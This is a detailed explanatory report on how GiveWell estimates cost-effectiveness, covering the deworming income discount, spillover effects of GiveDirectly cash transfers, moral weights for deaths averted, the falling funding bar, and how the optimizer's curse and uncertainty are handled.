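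The schooling figure comes from the Kenyan trial, where treated pupils completed 0.15 more grades on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researcher chose the highest of the three figures, 16%, because only one of the explanations has to be true. A colleague thought deworming might also work in some way the trials had not measured, since drugs have often saved lives before anyone understood how. GiveWell's 13% draws on this kind of analysis, a rougher calculation from the same prior, and a qualitative review of the evidence.

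The working paper acknowledges that it does not adjust for the quality of each study and that it assumes the three explanations do not interact. It also acknowledges that the researcher had not reviewed in depth the estimates it uses for how IQ and schooling affect income.

### From a 1.4% gain to a value per dollar

The 1.4% applies to children in Busia in the late 1990s, who had far more worms than most children do today. GiveWell's *Summary of 2020 Worm Burden Model* attributes this difference partly to an El Niño weather event during the trial. GiveWell therefore multiplies the income gain by the ratio of the worm burden in a program's area to the burden in the trial. This adjustment and the 13% are the two largest reductions in the model.

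GiveWell measures the burden by counting one heavy infection as four moderate ones and ignoring light infections. It calls the factor of four "highly uncertain". Ignoring light infections matters too, because they usually make up most of the total number of infections.

GiveWell then assumes that the extra income starts eight years after treatment and continues for 40 years. It discounts later benefits by 4% a year, so a dollar gained after eight years counts as 73 cents and a dollar gained after 48 years as about 15 cents.

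The example below shows how a tiny gain can still justify the cost. Its worm burden, income and treatment cost are invented, and it leaves out GiveWell's smaller adjustments.

- Income gain in the trial: about 11%
- After keeping 13% of it: 1.4%
- In an area with one-eighth of the trial's worm burden: 0.18%
- For someone who would otherwise earn $1,000 a year: about $1.80 a year
- Total over 40 years, after discounting: about $26
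- Cost of 2.4 years of treatment at $1 a year: $2.40

The benefit is about 11 times the cost, although the person would never notice the difference in income. Because the cost per child is so low, the program would still look worthwhile if most of the original effect disappeared.

The calculation assumes that the extra income is new wealth. If dewormed workers earn more partly by taking better jobs that others would have had, society gains less than the workers do. SoGive's *Economic losers*, an independent review of GiveWell's work on deworming, lowered the estimates from 12–19 times the value of cash to 6–10 times, mainly for this reason.

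### Whether the gain fades

In *Deworming and decay* (2022), the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on happiness, challenged the assumption that the income gain stays constant for 40 years. It calculated that the gain in the Kenyan data shrank by about 12% a year. If that trend continued, the total benefit would be 60% smaller, and nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended would fall below its funding threshold, then 10x.

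Hamory and colleagues found that deworming added roughly $85 a year to individual earnings in all three surveys, after adjusting for prices. The percentage gain declined because average earnings rose as people got older. GiveWell values percentage gains, so it gives the same dollar amount less weight over time.

GiveWell already knew about the decline but had not publicly explained why its analysis left the decline out. It told the Happier Lives Institute that the surveys were too imprecise to establish a trend, and that it had already discounted the effect by 87%. The institute disagreed. It pointed out that the overall effect of deworming was not statistically significant either, and argued that a general discount should not count as covering a specific problem found later.

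GiveWell then changed its model, though by much less than 60%. Cohen gave half the weight to the view that the gain really fades, and half to the view that the surveys are three imprecise measurements of one constant gain. The trend was open to doubt because many people were still in school at the 10-year survey, and researchers only began to count farm profits at the 15-year one. Cohen also looked at ten studies of other childhood programs or conditions. The effect on income shrank over time in three, grew in two and showed no clear pattern in five.

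Even putting full weight on the fading would have reduced the benefit by only 19%. Cohen applied a separate cut to each survey, and the largest gains got the largest cuts:

| Years after treatment | Gain in the surveys (log income) | Share kept | Gain GiveWell would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The gain in the surveys falls by about 70%, but the gain GiveWell would expect falls by only a fifth. GiveWell's prior was a constant gain of 1%. The trial barely changes GiveWell's view of how large the gain is, so it also has little effect on GiveWell's view of how fast the gain fades.

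Cohen estimates that the total discounted benefit, measured in log income, is 0.115 if the gain is constant and 0.093 if it fades. The average is 0.104, about 10% below the original figure. This treatment is consistent, but the small correction depends heavily on the prior of a constant gain, which Cohen based on a "shallow literature review". If the effects of similar programs usually fade, the correction should be larger.

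The change mattered less than differences between places. GiveWell's estimates before the change ranged from 38.3x for Deworm the World's program in Kenya to −1x for another charity's program in Zanzibar.

### Where deworming stands now

GiveWell has directed more than $163 million to deworming charities since 2010, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *A can of worms*. In 2022 it removed all four deworming programs from its list of Top Charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell now wanted programs on the list to have a high likelihood of significant impact, rather than a lower likelihood of enormous impact. GiveWell's Natalie Crispin said in a statement published by Evidence Action that GiveWell had not changed its opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness and would keep funding Deworm the World.

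GiveWell has since become less enthusiastic about deworming. It wrote in *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) that falling infection rates had left it unsure how cost-effective the programs in Kenya and India were. In August 2025 it announced that deworming was no longer a high priority. Its latest grant to Deworm the World was for $1.4 million, compared with the $276 million it is spending on nets in the DRC. The grant continues to support work in four Nigerian states, but GiveWell plans to stop funding the programs in Kenya and in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province after 2027.

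The share of Kenyan children with intestinal worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22, partly because the country's deworming program worked, so continuing it now does less good. GiveWell's model assumes that infections would return to their original level without its funding, so the model probably overstates the value of continuing. For Nigeria, where worms are still fairly common, GiveWell uses an older estimate of 11–15x that it did not update for the new grant.

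GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reassessed about $10 million in grants to help Indian states treat more children. GiveWell's best guess was 8x, with a middle range of 2x to 16x. The range mainly reflects uncertainty about how many more children took the pills because of the grants. GiveWell did not revisit its assumptions about income, including the 13%.

### Checking the 13%

The value of deworming in GiveWell's model is proportional to the 13%. If GiveWell kept only 4% of the income gain, as the analysis of weight suggested, its estimate for Nigeria would fall from 11–15x to about 3–5x. If it kept 26%, the estimate would double to 22–30x.

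GiveWell's staff chose the size of the adjustment by judgment, after comparing the surprisingly large effect in one study with the weak evidence for anything that could have caused it. GiveWell thinks the adjustment makes its model more accurate, but admits it doesn't know, because it cannot observe the true effect of deworming on income.

Researchers are surveying the Kenyan pupils again, and Cohen expects GiveWell to use the results to update its estimate. The survey can show whether the gap in living standards has lasted, but not whether deworming would have the same effect elsewhere. A new trial would have to be far larger, because the Kenyan trial's margin of error for consumption was about 14 percentage points either way, ten times the 1.4% gain GiveWell expects. To detect a gain that small reliably, researchers would need well over a hundred times as many schools, and then they would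 have to wait for the children to grow up.

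## How does GiveWell compare cash, income and lives saved?

GiveWell's 16x rating for nets in Ituri compares them with cash for very poor people. The rating depends on how much good the cash does, which researchers can partly measure. It also depends on how many doublings of income are worth as much as preventing a death, which is a moral judgment. GiveWell has changed its mind about both since 2019.

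### What a cash transfer is worth

GiveDirectly, an American charity, gives about $1,000 to each household in poor villages in Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. Households get the money once, by mobile phone, and can spend it as they like. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), 63% of recipients spent some of it on housing, 62% on food and 36% on livestock. Three trials measured spending on things like alcohol and cigarettes, and none found a meaningful increase.

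GiveWell values a rise in consumption by its percentage, so a dollar counts for more when someone has less. An extra $1,000 a year doubles the consumption of a person who lives on $1,000, which counts as one unit of value. For a person who lives on $2,000, the same money is a 50% rise and counts as 0.58 units. The formula is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old consumption, multiplied by 1.44 so that a doubling equals 1.

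Prices are lower in Kenya than in the United States, so GiveWell measures consumption in purchasing-power (PPP) dollars, which show what money would buy at American prices in 2017. The average transfer in Kenya is $865 in actual dollars, or $2,049 in PPP dollars. GiveWell estimates what $1 million does there in the first year:

- Recipients: 971 households, or 4,079 people
- Transfer per person: $488 (PPP)
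- Amount each person consumes in the first year: 57% of that, or $278
- Rise in consumption: from $652 to $930, or 43%
- Value per person: 1.44 × ln(930 ÷ 652), or 0.51 units
- Value for everyone: about 2,090 units

GiveWell assumes that households save or invest the rest, and that extra consumption per person drops to $84 in the second year and then shrinks by a fifth each year, to $14 in the tenth. Together the later years are worth slightly more than the first, and the total is 4,663 units. GiveWell subtracts 10% because better-off households probably gain more from the money, which leaves 4,196.

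Most of the trials suggest that the gains from cash fade over time. Haushofer and Shapiro found that Kenyan recipients were spending 22% more than other households after nine months. After three years the gap was 9% and no longer statistically significant. In a Ugandan program that gave people about $400, recipients were ahead after two and four years, but people who hadn't received the money had caught up by the ninth year.

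In contrast, an unpublished follow-up of a larger Kenyan trial found that recipients were still consuming 12% more after five to seven years. GiveWell gives this result little weight because outside researchers have not yet scrutinized it. Accepting it would raise the estimate for Kenya from 2.6x to 3.7x.

### What happens to the neighbors

The larger Kenyan trial is also the main reason GiveWell has greatly raised its estimate of how much good cash does. Dennis Egger and colleagues, including Edward Miguel of the deworming trial, ran it across 653 villages in Siaya, a county in western Kenya. Between 2014 and 2017, 10,500 households received about $1,000 each. Only households with thatched roofs qualified, about a third of the households in a typical village. The researchers varied how many villages in each area got money so they could compare places near a lot of new cash with places far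 from it.

About 19 months after the transfers, recipients were spending 13% more than households in distant villages. Nearby households that had received nothing, who outnumbered recipients about four to one, were also spending 13% more. Each dollar given generated an estimated $2.50 of economic activity, while prices rose only 0.1%.

Their explanation is that local businesses had spare capacity. A miller with a half-idle machine can grind more grain without charging more, and then spends the extra income at other shops. In a later survey, the team found that shopkeepers spent only half their time on productive work. Of the small businesses they asked, 40% said that producing 10% more would not raise their costs at all.

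GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) calls the trial high-quality but gives reasons for caution. The $2.50 estimate is imprecise, and a test could not rule out, at the usual 5% level, that neighbors gained nothing. Four other studies of GiveDirectly's program found no benefit to neighbors, or a small loss. GiveWell also expects prices to rise more in remote places. In isolated parts of the Philippines where many families received government cash, the price of perishable foods such as eggs and fish rose by 6–8%.

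One of GiveDirectly's founders co-authored the trial, but the team published its analysis plan before looking at the data. GiveWell paid for an independent reanalysis, which found no major problems.

In the end, GiveWell kept less than half of the spillover. For Kenya, it multiplied the $2.50 by:

- 70%, to remove the recipients' own gains
- 60%, for doubts about the result
- 80%, because GiveDirectly now works in different places and pays every household in a village
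- 80%, because the neighbors who gain are mostly better off

This puts the benefit to neighbors at about two-thirds of the benefit to recipients. Without the last three cuts, it would be 175%. The cut for better-off neighbors has some direct support, since households too well-off to qualify gained $411 a year, while poorer households that received no transfers gained only $21. GiveWell calls its adjustments speculative. Some of the economists it consulted thought the estimate too generous, and others too cautious.

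### Fewer child deaths, at a high price

In a follow-up of the same trial, Michael Walker and colleagues traced about 90% of the original households, nearly 65,000. Deaths among recipients' children under five were 45% lower during the roughly two years of payments. There was no such reduction among children born after the payments ended.

GiveWell halved this effect because it could not find a convincing explanation for such a large fall. The result also implied that recipients' children were a third less likely to die than the average Kenyan child, even though their families were poorer. With the smaller effect, $1 million prevents about six child deaths in Kenya.

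Accepting the full effect would double that to about 12, but each death averted would still cost more than $80,000. Cash is an expensive way to save lives because many households have no young children, and most young children would survive anyway. The full effect would raise the overall estimate for Kenya only from 2.6x to 2.9x.

The table shows how GiveWell's estimate grew as it added each change.

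| Estimate after including | Kenya | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| Gains to neighbors | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| Fewer deaths | 2.1x | 2.4x |
| New data on how poor recipients are | 2.2x | 3.1x |
| Longer-lasting gains | 2.4x | 3.5x |
| Smaller effects | 2.6x | 3.8x |

In its old model, GiveWell assumed that recipients everywhere were about as poor as those in Kenya. It now thinks the average recipient in Malawi consumes $470 a year (PPP), compared with $652 in Kenya, so the same amount of money raises consumption by a larger percentage in Malawi.

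The new estimates still depend heavily on how skeptical GiveWell is about the trial in Siaya. If GiveWell accepted both the full benefit to neighbors and the unpublished finding that gains last, and kept its other inputs, its model would give about 6x in Kenya and 9x in Malawi. GiveDirectly would then reach or pass the threshold GiveWell sets for its own grants.

### From GiveDirectly to $2.15 a day

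For years GiveWell used GiveDirectly's program as its benchmark and reported the cost-effectiveness of other programs as multiples of "cash". GiveWell's *GiveDirectly* (2020) explains that cash transfers can absorb a lot of money, so GiveWell was unlikely to fund anything less cost-effective. The case for cash also needed less evidence than the case for most programs.

If GiveWell had updated the benchmark to the new estimate in November 2024, a 16x program would have become roughly 5x, although nothing about the program had changed. GiveWell instead kept the old value of 0.003355 units per dollar, so for the next year "1x" reflected its pre-2024 estimate of the value of cash in Kenya.

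In November 2025 GiveWell separated the benchmark from GiveDirectly. It now uses the cost of doubling consumption for someone who lives on $2.15 a day in 2017 PPP dollars, which was the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set the benchmark. The $2.15 is in PPP dollars but donors give actual dollars, so the calculation needs a conversion. Here it is with the Kenyan exchange rate implied by GiveWell's figures for the transfers:

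- Consumption for a year: $2.15 × 365, or $785 (PPP)
- PPP dollars per actual dollar: $2,049 ÷ $865, or 2.37
- Actual cost of a doubling: $785 ÷ 2.37, or $331
- Value per dollar: 1 ÷ $331, or 0.0030 units

The person therefore lives on about 91 cents a day in actual dollars. Skipping the conversion would give 0.0013 units per dollar and make every other program look 2.4 times better than it should. The result also varies by country. In Malawi, where prices are lower still, the same calculation gives about 0.0037.

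The benchmark is an average over the whole doubling. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so in the Kenyan example the first dollar is worth about 0.0044 units and the last about 0.0022.

GiveWell chose this definition partly because it gives almost the same number as the old one, which keeps old and new multiples comparable. The definition leaves out gains to neighbors and effects on health, so GiveDirectly's actual program now rates 3x to 4x, even though GiveWell based the scale on cash. A program at 6x is about twice as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's, although readers used to the old wording might think it is six times as cost-effective.

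### The falling funding bar

GiveWell's funding bar, the multiple a program usually needs to get a grant, was 10x in 2022. By December 2024 it was 8x, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns*, and still 8x in November 2025. GiveWell had lowered it to 6x by May 2026. It lowers the bar when it expects to have more money, because it can then fund good programs it would otherwise have to turn down.

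The last column below shows what a program would have to achieve if its only benefit were preventing young children's deaths from malaria. It uses GiveWell's current value of 116 units for each death prevented and the older, more exact benchmark of 0.003355.

| Date | Bar | Units per dollar | Highest cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10x | 0.034 | $3,500 |
| December 2024 | 8x | 0.027 | $4,300 |
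| May 2026 | 6x | 0.020 | $5,800 |

A dollar spent at GiveWell's bar now does 40% less good than it did in 2022. An AI safety project that does as much good as $1 million spent at the bar in 2022 would therefore match about $1.7 million spent there today, even with the same assumptions about the project.

### How much a death averted counts

GiveWell's moral weights say how many units of value each kind of benefit is worth. The weight on a death averted depends on the person's age:

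| Age at death | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Newborn | 84 |
| One to four | 127 |
| Five to nine | 134 |
| Forty | 86 |
| Over eighty | 12 |

GiveWell assigns 116 units to preventing the death of a child under five from malaria and 73 to preventing the death of anyone older. Both figures are averages over the ages at which people die of the disease. GiveWell also assigns 2.3 units to preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to illness or disability.

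In 2008 GiveWell preferred to let donors judge how to value cash, income and lives saved against each other. Later it asked each staff member for a set of weights and combined the results. By 2019 the staff weights were about 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. The weights shifted when people joined or left, and staff knew little about the lives of the people the programs served.

After surveying poor people in Ghana and Kenya, GiveWell moved both weights to 100. In 2020 it set weights for different ages, basing 60% on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 30% on the years of life lost to a death, and 10% on the weights of one staff member whose views were close to the staff median (GiveWell 2020). It then scaled the results so that the average for malaria deaths under and over five stayed at 100. A later update to the data on ages lowered that average to about 95.

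The donors' answers therefore affect how GiveWell compares a newborn with a 40-year-old, but not how it compares a death with extra income. GiveWell never asked the donors about income. It chose the 100 in 2019 as a round number above staff members' values and below all the survey results.

### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

IDinsight, a research organization that works in poor countries, interviewed about 1,820 people in extreme poverty for the survey. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main methods.

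In one exercise, interviewers asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a vaccine that would cut this to 15. People were willing to pay an average of $204 to protect a child in this way. Since 200 such vaccines would prevent one death, IDinsight put the value of a child's life at about $40,800. It then divided this by $286, the estimated cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and got 143 units.

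In the other method, interviewers asked people to choose between programs for their community. For example, one program might save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while another would save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families. The interviewers kept raising the amount of cash to see when people would switch.

| Source of weights | Child under five | Older person |
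|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: paying for a vaccine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choosing between programs | 318 | 167 |

Both methods produced a higher value for saving lives than GiveWell's staff had assigned, and a higher value for saving children than for saving adults. Staff had thought people might care more about saving adults, who support families.

The exact numbers are much less reliable. At first, only 34% of people correctly said that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000. In an early pilot, people offered a vaccine that was 30 times as effective were willing to pay only about twice as much. If that pattern held in the full survey, asking about a risk reduction 30 times as large would have produced a value of life about one-fifteenth as high.

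In the community choices, about 38% of people always chose to save the extra life, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers, and their answers pulled up the average. The central estimate was about $201,000 per life in Ghana but $14,500 in Kenya, and both had standard errors several times larger than the estimates. IDinsight's method also implied that people over 40 had negative value to their communities, though it is unlikely that anyone meant this.

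GiveWell paid for new pilots in Kenya and India in 2025. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that giving people time to think, checking their understanding and rewarding careful answers did not make their preferences more consistent. The Kenyan results were similar to those from 2019, and about a quarter of respondents still refused to trade a child's life for any amount of cash. This makes it less likely that the refusals in the first survey were a fluke, but it doesn't settle what number GiveWell should use for people who reject the trade.

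### Nets and cash under other weights

GiveWell has published detailed models of both nets and GiveDirectly's transfers in Uganda, so the two programs can be compared there under different weights. In the net model, preventing deaths of young children makes up 59% of the main benefits, preventing deaths of older people 9% and increasing later income 32%. The table compares the programs when the value of preventing deaths is changed in both models and everything else stays the same.

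| Moral weights | Nets | GiveDirectly |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's current weights | 15.5x | 2.8x |
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 10x | 2.6x |
| Survey: choosing between programs | 33x | 3.4x |

Nets come out ahead each time, by between four and ten times. Cash barely moves because most of its value comes from consumption.

Nets would beat cash even if preventing deaths counted for nothing (about 5x versus 2.4x), but only because of the income gains GiveWell infers from the old DDT campaigns. Without those gains, nets would still beat cash as long as preventing a child's death counted for at least about 27 units, which is under a quarter of the current weight.

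The weights matter more for programs close to the funding bar. With staff weights, nets in Uganda would easily clear today's 6x bar but would only just have met the 10x bar of 2022. In GiveWell's example, doubling the value of consumption would raise a life-saving program from 10x to 12x, because such programs also raise incomes. A program that only raises incomes would go from 6x to 12x. GiveWell currently funds few programs that only raise incomes, and expects it would fund more if it made this change.

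### Whose preferences, and which measure?

IDinsight argues that the people a program serves should have a large say in these choices. Its *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the 2019 survey with moving money toward health programs, particularly those that save young children. On that view, it is odd that the views of 70 wealthy donors get 60% of the weight in setting how the value of saving a life varies with age.

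GiveWell defends its use of the donors' values mostly on practical grounds. The donors gave separate values for stillbirths, newborns and one-year-olds, but the survey in Ghana and Kenya did not. The survey's detailed results by age were erratic, with seven- and eight-year-olds valued far above children of six or nine. GiveWell also wants donors to recognize their own values in its recommendations. It acknowledges that the donors were not a diverse group and knew little about the lives of the people affected.

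GiveWell also doubts that it should simply adopt the survey's answers, even if they were accurate. If a life were worth more than $10 million in cash transfers, governments in poor countries would have to spend very differently. Some respondents said life was sacred and nobody could compare it with money. This view gives little guidance to a funder with a limited budget, which has to make the comparison anyway.

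GiveWell could also rely on DALYs, which would save it from setting its own weights for each disease, but they leave out both grief and income. They also value a death by the years of life lost, so a newborn's death counts for more than a five-year-old's, a ranking that GiveWell's staff and donors mostly disagreed with. GiveWell still uses years of life lost for part of its age weights and the standard disability ratings for many illnesses.

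GiveWell has also compared its weights with those used by governments and health organizations. In 2017, its best guess was that their values implied about 93 units for a young child's death and 75 for an older person's, close to its own 116 and 73. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because few of the underlying studies came from poor countries.

Some critics would rather measure how satisfied people are with their lives. The usual unit is the WELLBY, a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year. In 2023 GiveWell used it to compare nets with StrongMinds, a charity that provides group therapy for depression. It estimated 70 WELLBYs per $1,000 for nets and 17 for StrongMinds. GiveWell thinks the approach deserves more study and could lead to different weights if used for everything. GiveWell does not count the effect of cash on mental health separately, because survey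 respondents may already have considered it when they said how much they valued money.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* pointed out that GiveWell valued consumption with a logarithm, which makes every doubling equally valuable, but assumed elsewhere in the same model that later doublings matter less. Using the second assumption throughout would make two doublings worth 1.66 units instead of 2, and would have raised the old estimate for cash by 11%. A commenter objected that the evidence for the second assumption came from Britain, where people are many times richer than GiveDirectly's recipients.

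A reader of GiveWell's blog questioned whether the comparison between cash and health programs was still fair, since GiveWell now counts gains to neighbors for cash but not for the extra income that nets bring. A GiveWell employee replied that cash reaches whole villages at once and stimulates local trade. She expected less of an effect from health programs because their income gains are smaller and more spread out, but GiveWell had not yet studied the question.

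People also ask why recipients don't buy nets with their cash if nets do so much more good. GiveWell cites an experiment in which the share of people who took a net fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to 60 cents. Shops in remote areas often have no nets to sell, and buyers have little reason to consider that their net also protects their neighbors.

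## How does GiveWell handle uncertainty in its estimates?

GiveWell decides most grants by comparing one number, its best guess of a program's cost-effectiveness, with its funding bar. Many of the inputs to that estimate could be wrong, some too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel out across the grants GiveWell makes, because it funds only the programs with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high partly because of errors.

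An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose GiveWell studies ten programs that are all really worth 5x, just below its 6x bar, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2x, 5x or 8x. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 98% chance that at least one program will appear to be worth 8x. GiveWell would fund every program with an 8x estimate and get only 5x. Now add ten programs that are really worth 5.5x and that researchers can measure to within 0.3x. None of them would reach the bar, even though all of them are better than the ones GiveWell funded.

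This is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that it occurs even when each estimate is unbiased, and that biased estimates can make it worse.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal measured the effect in simulations of 30 imaginary charities. The true number of lives saved had a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The charity with the highest estimate typically saved about 50 fewer lives than estimated. When titotal made the errors four times as large for half of the charities, one of these speculative charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and picked the one with the highest estimate among the rest would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

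The standard correction is to move each estimate toward a prior, and to move uncertain estimates further. With titotal's numbers, and a prior of zero lives saved, the share of each estimate to keep is:

- Well-measured charities: 1 ÷ (1 + (50 ÷ 100)²), or 80%
- Speculative charities: 1 ÷ (1 + (200 ÷ 100)²), or 20%

An estimate of 250 lives then becomes 200 for a well-measured charity and 50 for a speculative one. This adjustment works very well in the simulation, where titotal knows how large the errors are. A real evaluator sees only the estimates and has to guess how much of the variation between them is error.

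### Haber's proposal

Noah Haber's *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022) shared first place in a contest GiveWell held for criticism of its work. Haber argued that funding programs whenever the best guess of their cost-effectiveness is above a set bar makes GiveWell risk-seeking in practice, because uncertain programs are more likely to clear the bar by luck.

Haber wanted GiveWell to replace each input with a range of possible values, run a Monte Carlo simulation, and base decisions on a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. A program would then have to do well even in a fairly pessimistic case.

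One commenter replied that the curse may do little harm if a few programs are far better than the rest. In the commenter's example, if true cost-effectiveness followed a bell curve, a program at the 99th percentile would be only about 1 unit better than one at the 95th (4.5 versus 3.5). With a more lopsided distribution, the gap would be 10 units (17.5 versus 7.5), too large for ordinary errors to hide. Haber answered that the bell curve was only meant to simplify the explanation, and that the proposed rule depends mostly on how bad the low results are. The objection depends on how large GiveWell's errors were compared with the real differences between programs, which nobody in the exchange knew.

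### GiveWell's answer

GiveWell replied in December 2023 that it already deals with most of the problem by adjusting inputs before they enter the model. It keeps 74% of the effect on deaths that a Cochrane review found for vitamin A supplements, because many of the trials are old and the supplements reduced measles and diarrhea by less than the fall in deaths would suggest. It takes the trials of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, since they were well run and their results agreed. Its most extreme adjustment is the 87% cut to deworming's effect on income.

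GiveWell argued that applying a low-percentile rule on top of these adjustments would count the same doubt twice. For example, if deworming has a 13% chance of delivering the full income gain and an 87% chance of delivering nothing, its 20th-percentile benefit is zero, so the rule would reject it at any price. The same rule would assign zero value to any AI safety project with more than a 20% chance of achieving nothing, however much good it might do if it worked.

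GiveWell could avoid the double counting by removing its adjustments, entering the raw data and correcting only the final result. It thinks this would work in principle but badly in practice. Its staff have some sense of how much a deworming pill could plausibly raise someone's income, but much less sense of what cost-effectiveness figure would be plausible. They would also be less likely to notice a mistaken input if they didn't need each input to be believable.

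In theory, GiveWell is right that good enough inputs solve the problem, because the programs with the highest estimates would not disappoint on average if each best guess allowed correctly for the chance of error. But titotal isn't fully convinced, because GiveWell seems to adjust each program separately without considering that it will then choose the ones with the highest estimates. As with deworming, GiveWell can't check whether its adjustments are the right size.

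### Percentile ranges

To show more of its uncertainty, GiveWell planned to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs and, in some cases, for the final result. Its first example was the simplified model of nets in Uganda, which had a best guess of 18x and a range of 7x to 27x. That range covers the middle half of the simulated results, so by GiveWell's estimate there was a one-in-four chance that the nets were worth less than 7x.

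GiveWell's staff base the percentiles on their own beliefs. GiveWell considered using the confidence intervals in published studies but thought they were too narrow, because they leave out doubts about how researchers ran a study. Some inputs, such as the chance that another funder would step in, have no confidence interval.

GiveWell's full report on nets, which puts Uganda at 15.5x, shows what happens when one input at a time moves to its 25th or 75th percentile:

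| Input | Middle range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly malaria death rate without nets | 0.3% to 0.9% | 8x to 21x |
| Discount for effect on other funders | 58% to 14% | 10x to 20x |
| Cost per child reached | $30 to $19 | 11x to 18x |
| Years of protection | 1.5 to 2.3 | 12x to 18x |
| Income's share of benefits | 19% to 42% | 13x to 18x |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 45% to 58% | 14x to 17x |

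As in Ituri, the death rate matters most, and the input with the best trial evidence matters least. A table like this helps GiveWell decide what to research next, but it can't show the overall range, because several inputs may be wrong at once.

### Noisy data taken at face value

GiveWell's defense depends on staff adjusting their inputs, and GiveWell published two cases in which they had not. The first involved insecticide resistance. In many countries, the share of mosquitoes killed by insecticide ranges from 0% to 100% across tests. GiveWell averaged each country's tests, and as a result reduced its estimate of the effect of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighboring Nigeria.

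Nets in Chad looked less than half as effective as nets in Nigeria, and GiveWell thinks it may have sent too little money to Chad as a result. A better method would assume neighboring countries are probably similar and move their estimates closer together.

The second case was the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents a common cause of severe diarrhea. GiveWell divided one set of estimated deaths by another, which implied that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's diarrhea deaths in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. If so, the vaccine would hardly reduce diarrhea deaths in Bihar. But the vaccine had cut severe rotavirus illness by 54% in an Indian trial.

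GiveWell found more problems of this kind when it had about five researchers spend two weeks looking for flaws in the case for each of its four Top Charities. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports that GiveWell's main source for child death rates in Nigerian states differed greatly from United Nations estimates. States with higher rates in one source tended to have lower rates in the other, so the choice of source could decide which states got money. The UN estimate of malaria deaths was about 2.5 times the one GiveWell used for Chad and less than half the one it used for Uganda.

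The team found nothing that seriously weakened the case for any of the four charities. GiveWell guessed that fixing the problems would redirect between 2% and 12% of its grants that year.

The team also missed signs of publication bias in the vitamin A trials until outside critics pointed them out. Publication bias arises when researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. In a podcast recorded in March 2026, GiveWell researcher Stephan Guyenet said that one statistical correction for this bias cut the estimated effect in half.

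GiveWell has since lowered its estimate of how much vitamin A reduces deaths today. The trials found 19% fewer deaths on average, but GiveWell now expects 1% to 11% fewer, depending on the place, with a median of 4%. Most of the difference comes from changes since the trials, including the spread of measles vaccination, rather than doubts about the trials.

Even so, GiveWell rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25x, partly because the supplements cost only $1 to $2 per child per year and partly because it can now choose the places where they should help most. This choice is also subject to the optimizer's curse. A 2021 survey in Nigeria found that either 54% or 1.2% of young children lacked vitamin A, depending on which biological marker the researchers used. If GiveWell picks places using data this unreliable, it will probably pick some where the data are wrong.

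### What outside simulations found

Several people have built their own Monte Carlo versions of GiveWell's models. Alex Bates's *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022) applies techniques that are routine in health economics. In 500 runs, the deworming charity Sightsavers was the most cost-effective about a third of the time and the vitamin A charity Helen Keller Intl about another third. The Against Malaria Foundation and two other deworming charities shared most of the rest, and GiveDirectly didn't come first.

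Malaria Consortium, which delivers seasonal malaria medicine, had a good average result but came first in only about 5% of runs. Whenever the simulation made malaria deadlier, nets improved as well and stayed slightly ahead, so the low percentage doesn't mean that Malaria Consortium is a bad charity.

Bates warned readers not to rely on these results, because the ranges were guesses. Each input could vary by 5%, 20% or 50%, depending on how certain Bates was of it. Some of the most influential inputs, such as how much to discount future benefits, were value judgments that more data can't settle.

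A simulation can also estimate how much it is worth paying to learn an input's true value. Bates put the value of repeating the Kenyan deworming trial at roughly $500,000. A trial large enough to give a clear answer would probably cost far more.

Sempere argued in *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* that GiveWell's final estimates might change if it used ranges throughout. In Bates's version, which also used ranges, the Against Malaria Foundation and Helen Keller Intl overtook Sightsavers on average, probably because Bates let the discount rate fall further than it could rise. Tanae Rao, who built a complete version with Sam Nolan and Hannah Rokebrand, reports in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* that the averages changed only slightly. This is to be expected if the inputs are independent and each range averages out to GiveWell's best guess,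 because the model mostly multiplies its inputs, and the product of independent inputs has an average equal to the product of their averages.

When Rao moved the uncertain estimates toward a prior, New Incentives, which pays small sums to Nigerian parents who get their babies vaccinated, fell from second to fourth among the Top Charities. It stayed second when the simulation included only an eighth of the uncertainty, and came third with a quarter. Rao argued that GiveWell should therefore model all of its uncertainty, because modeling only part of it can produce a different ranking.

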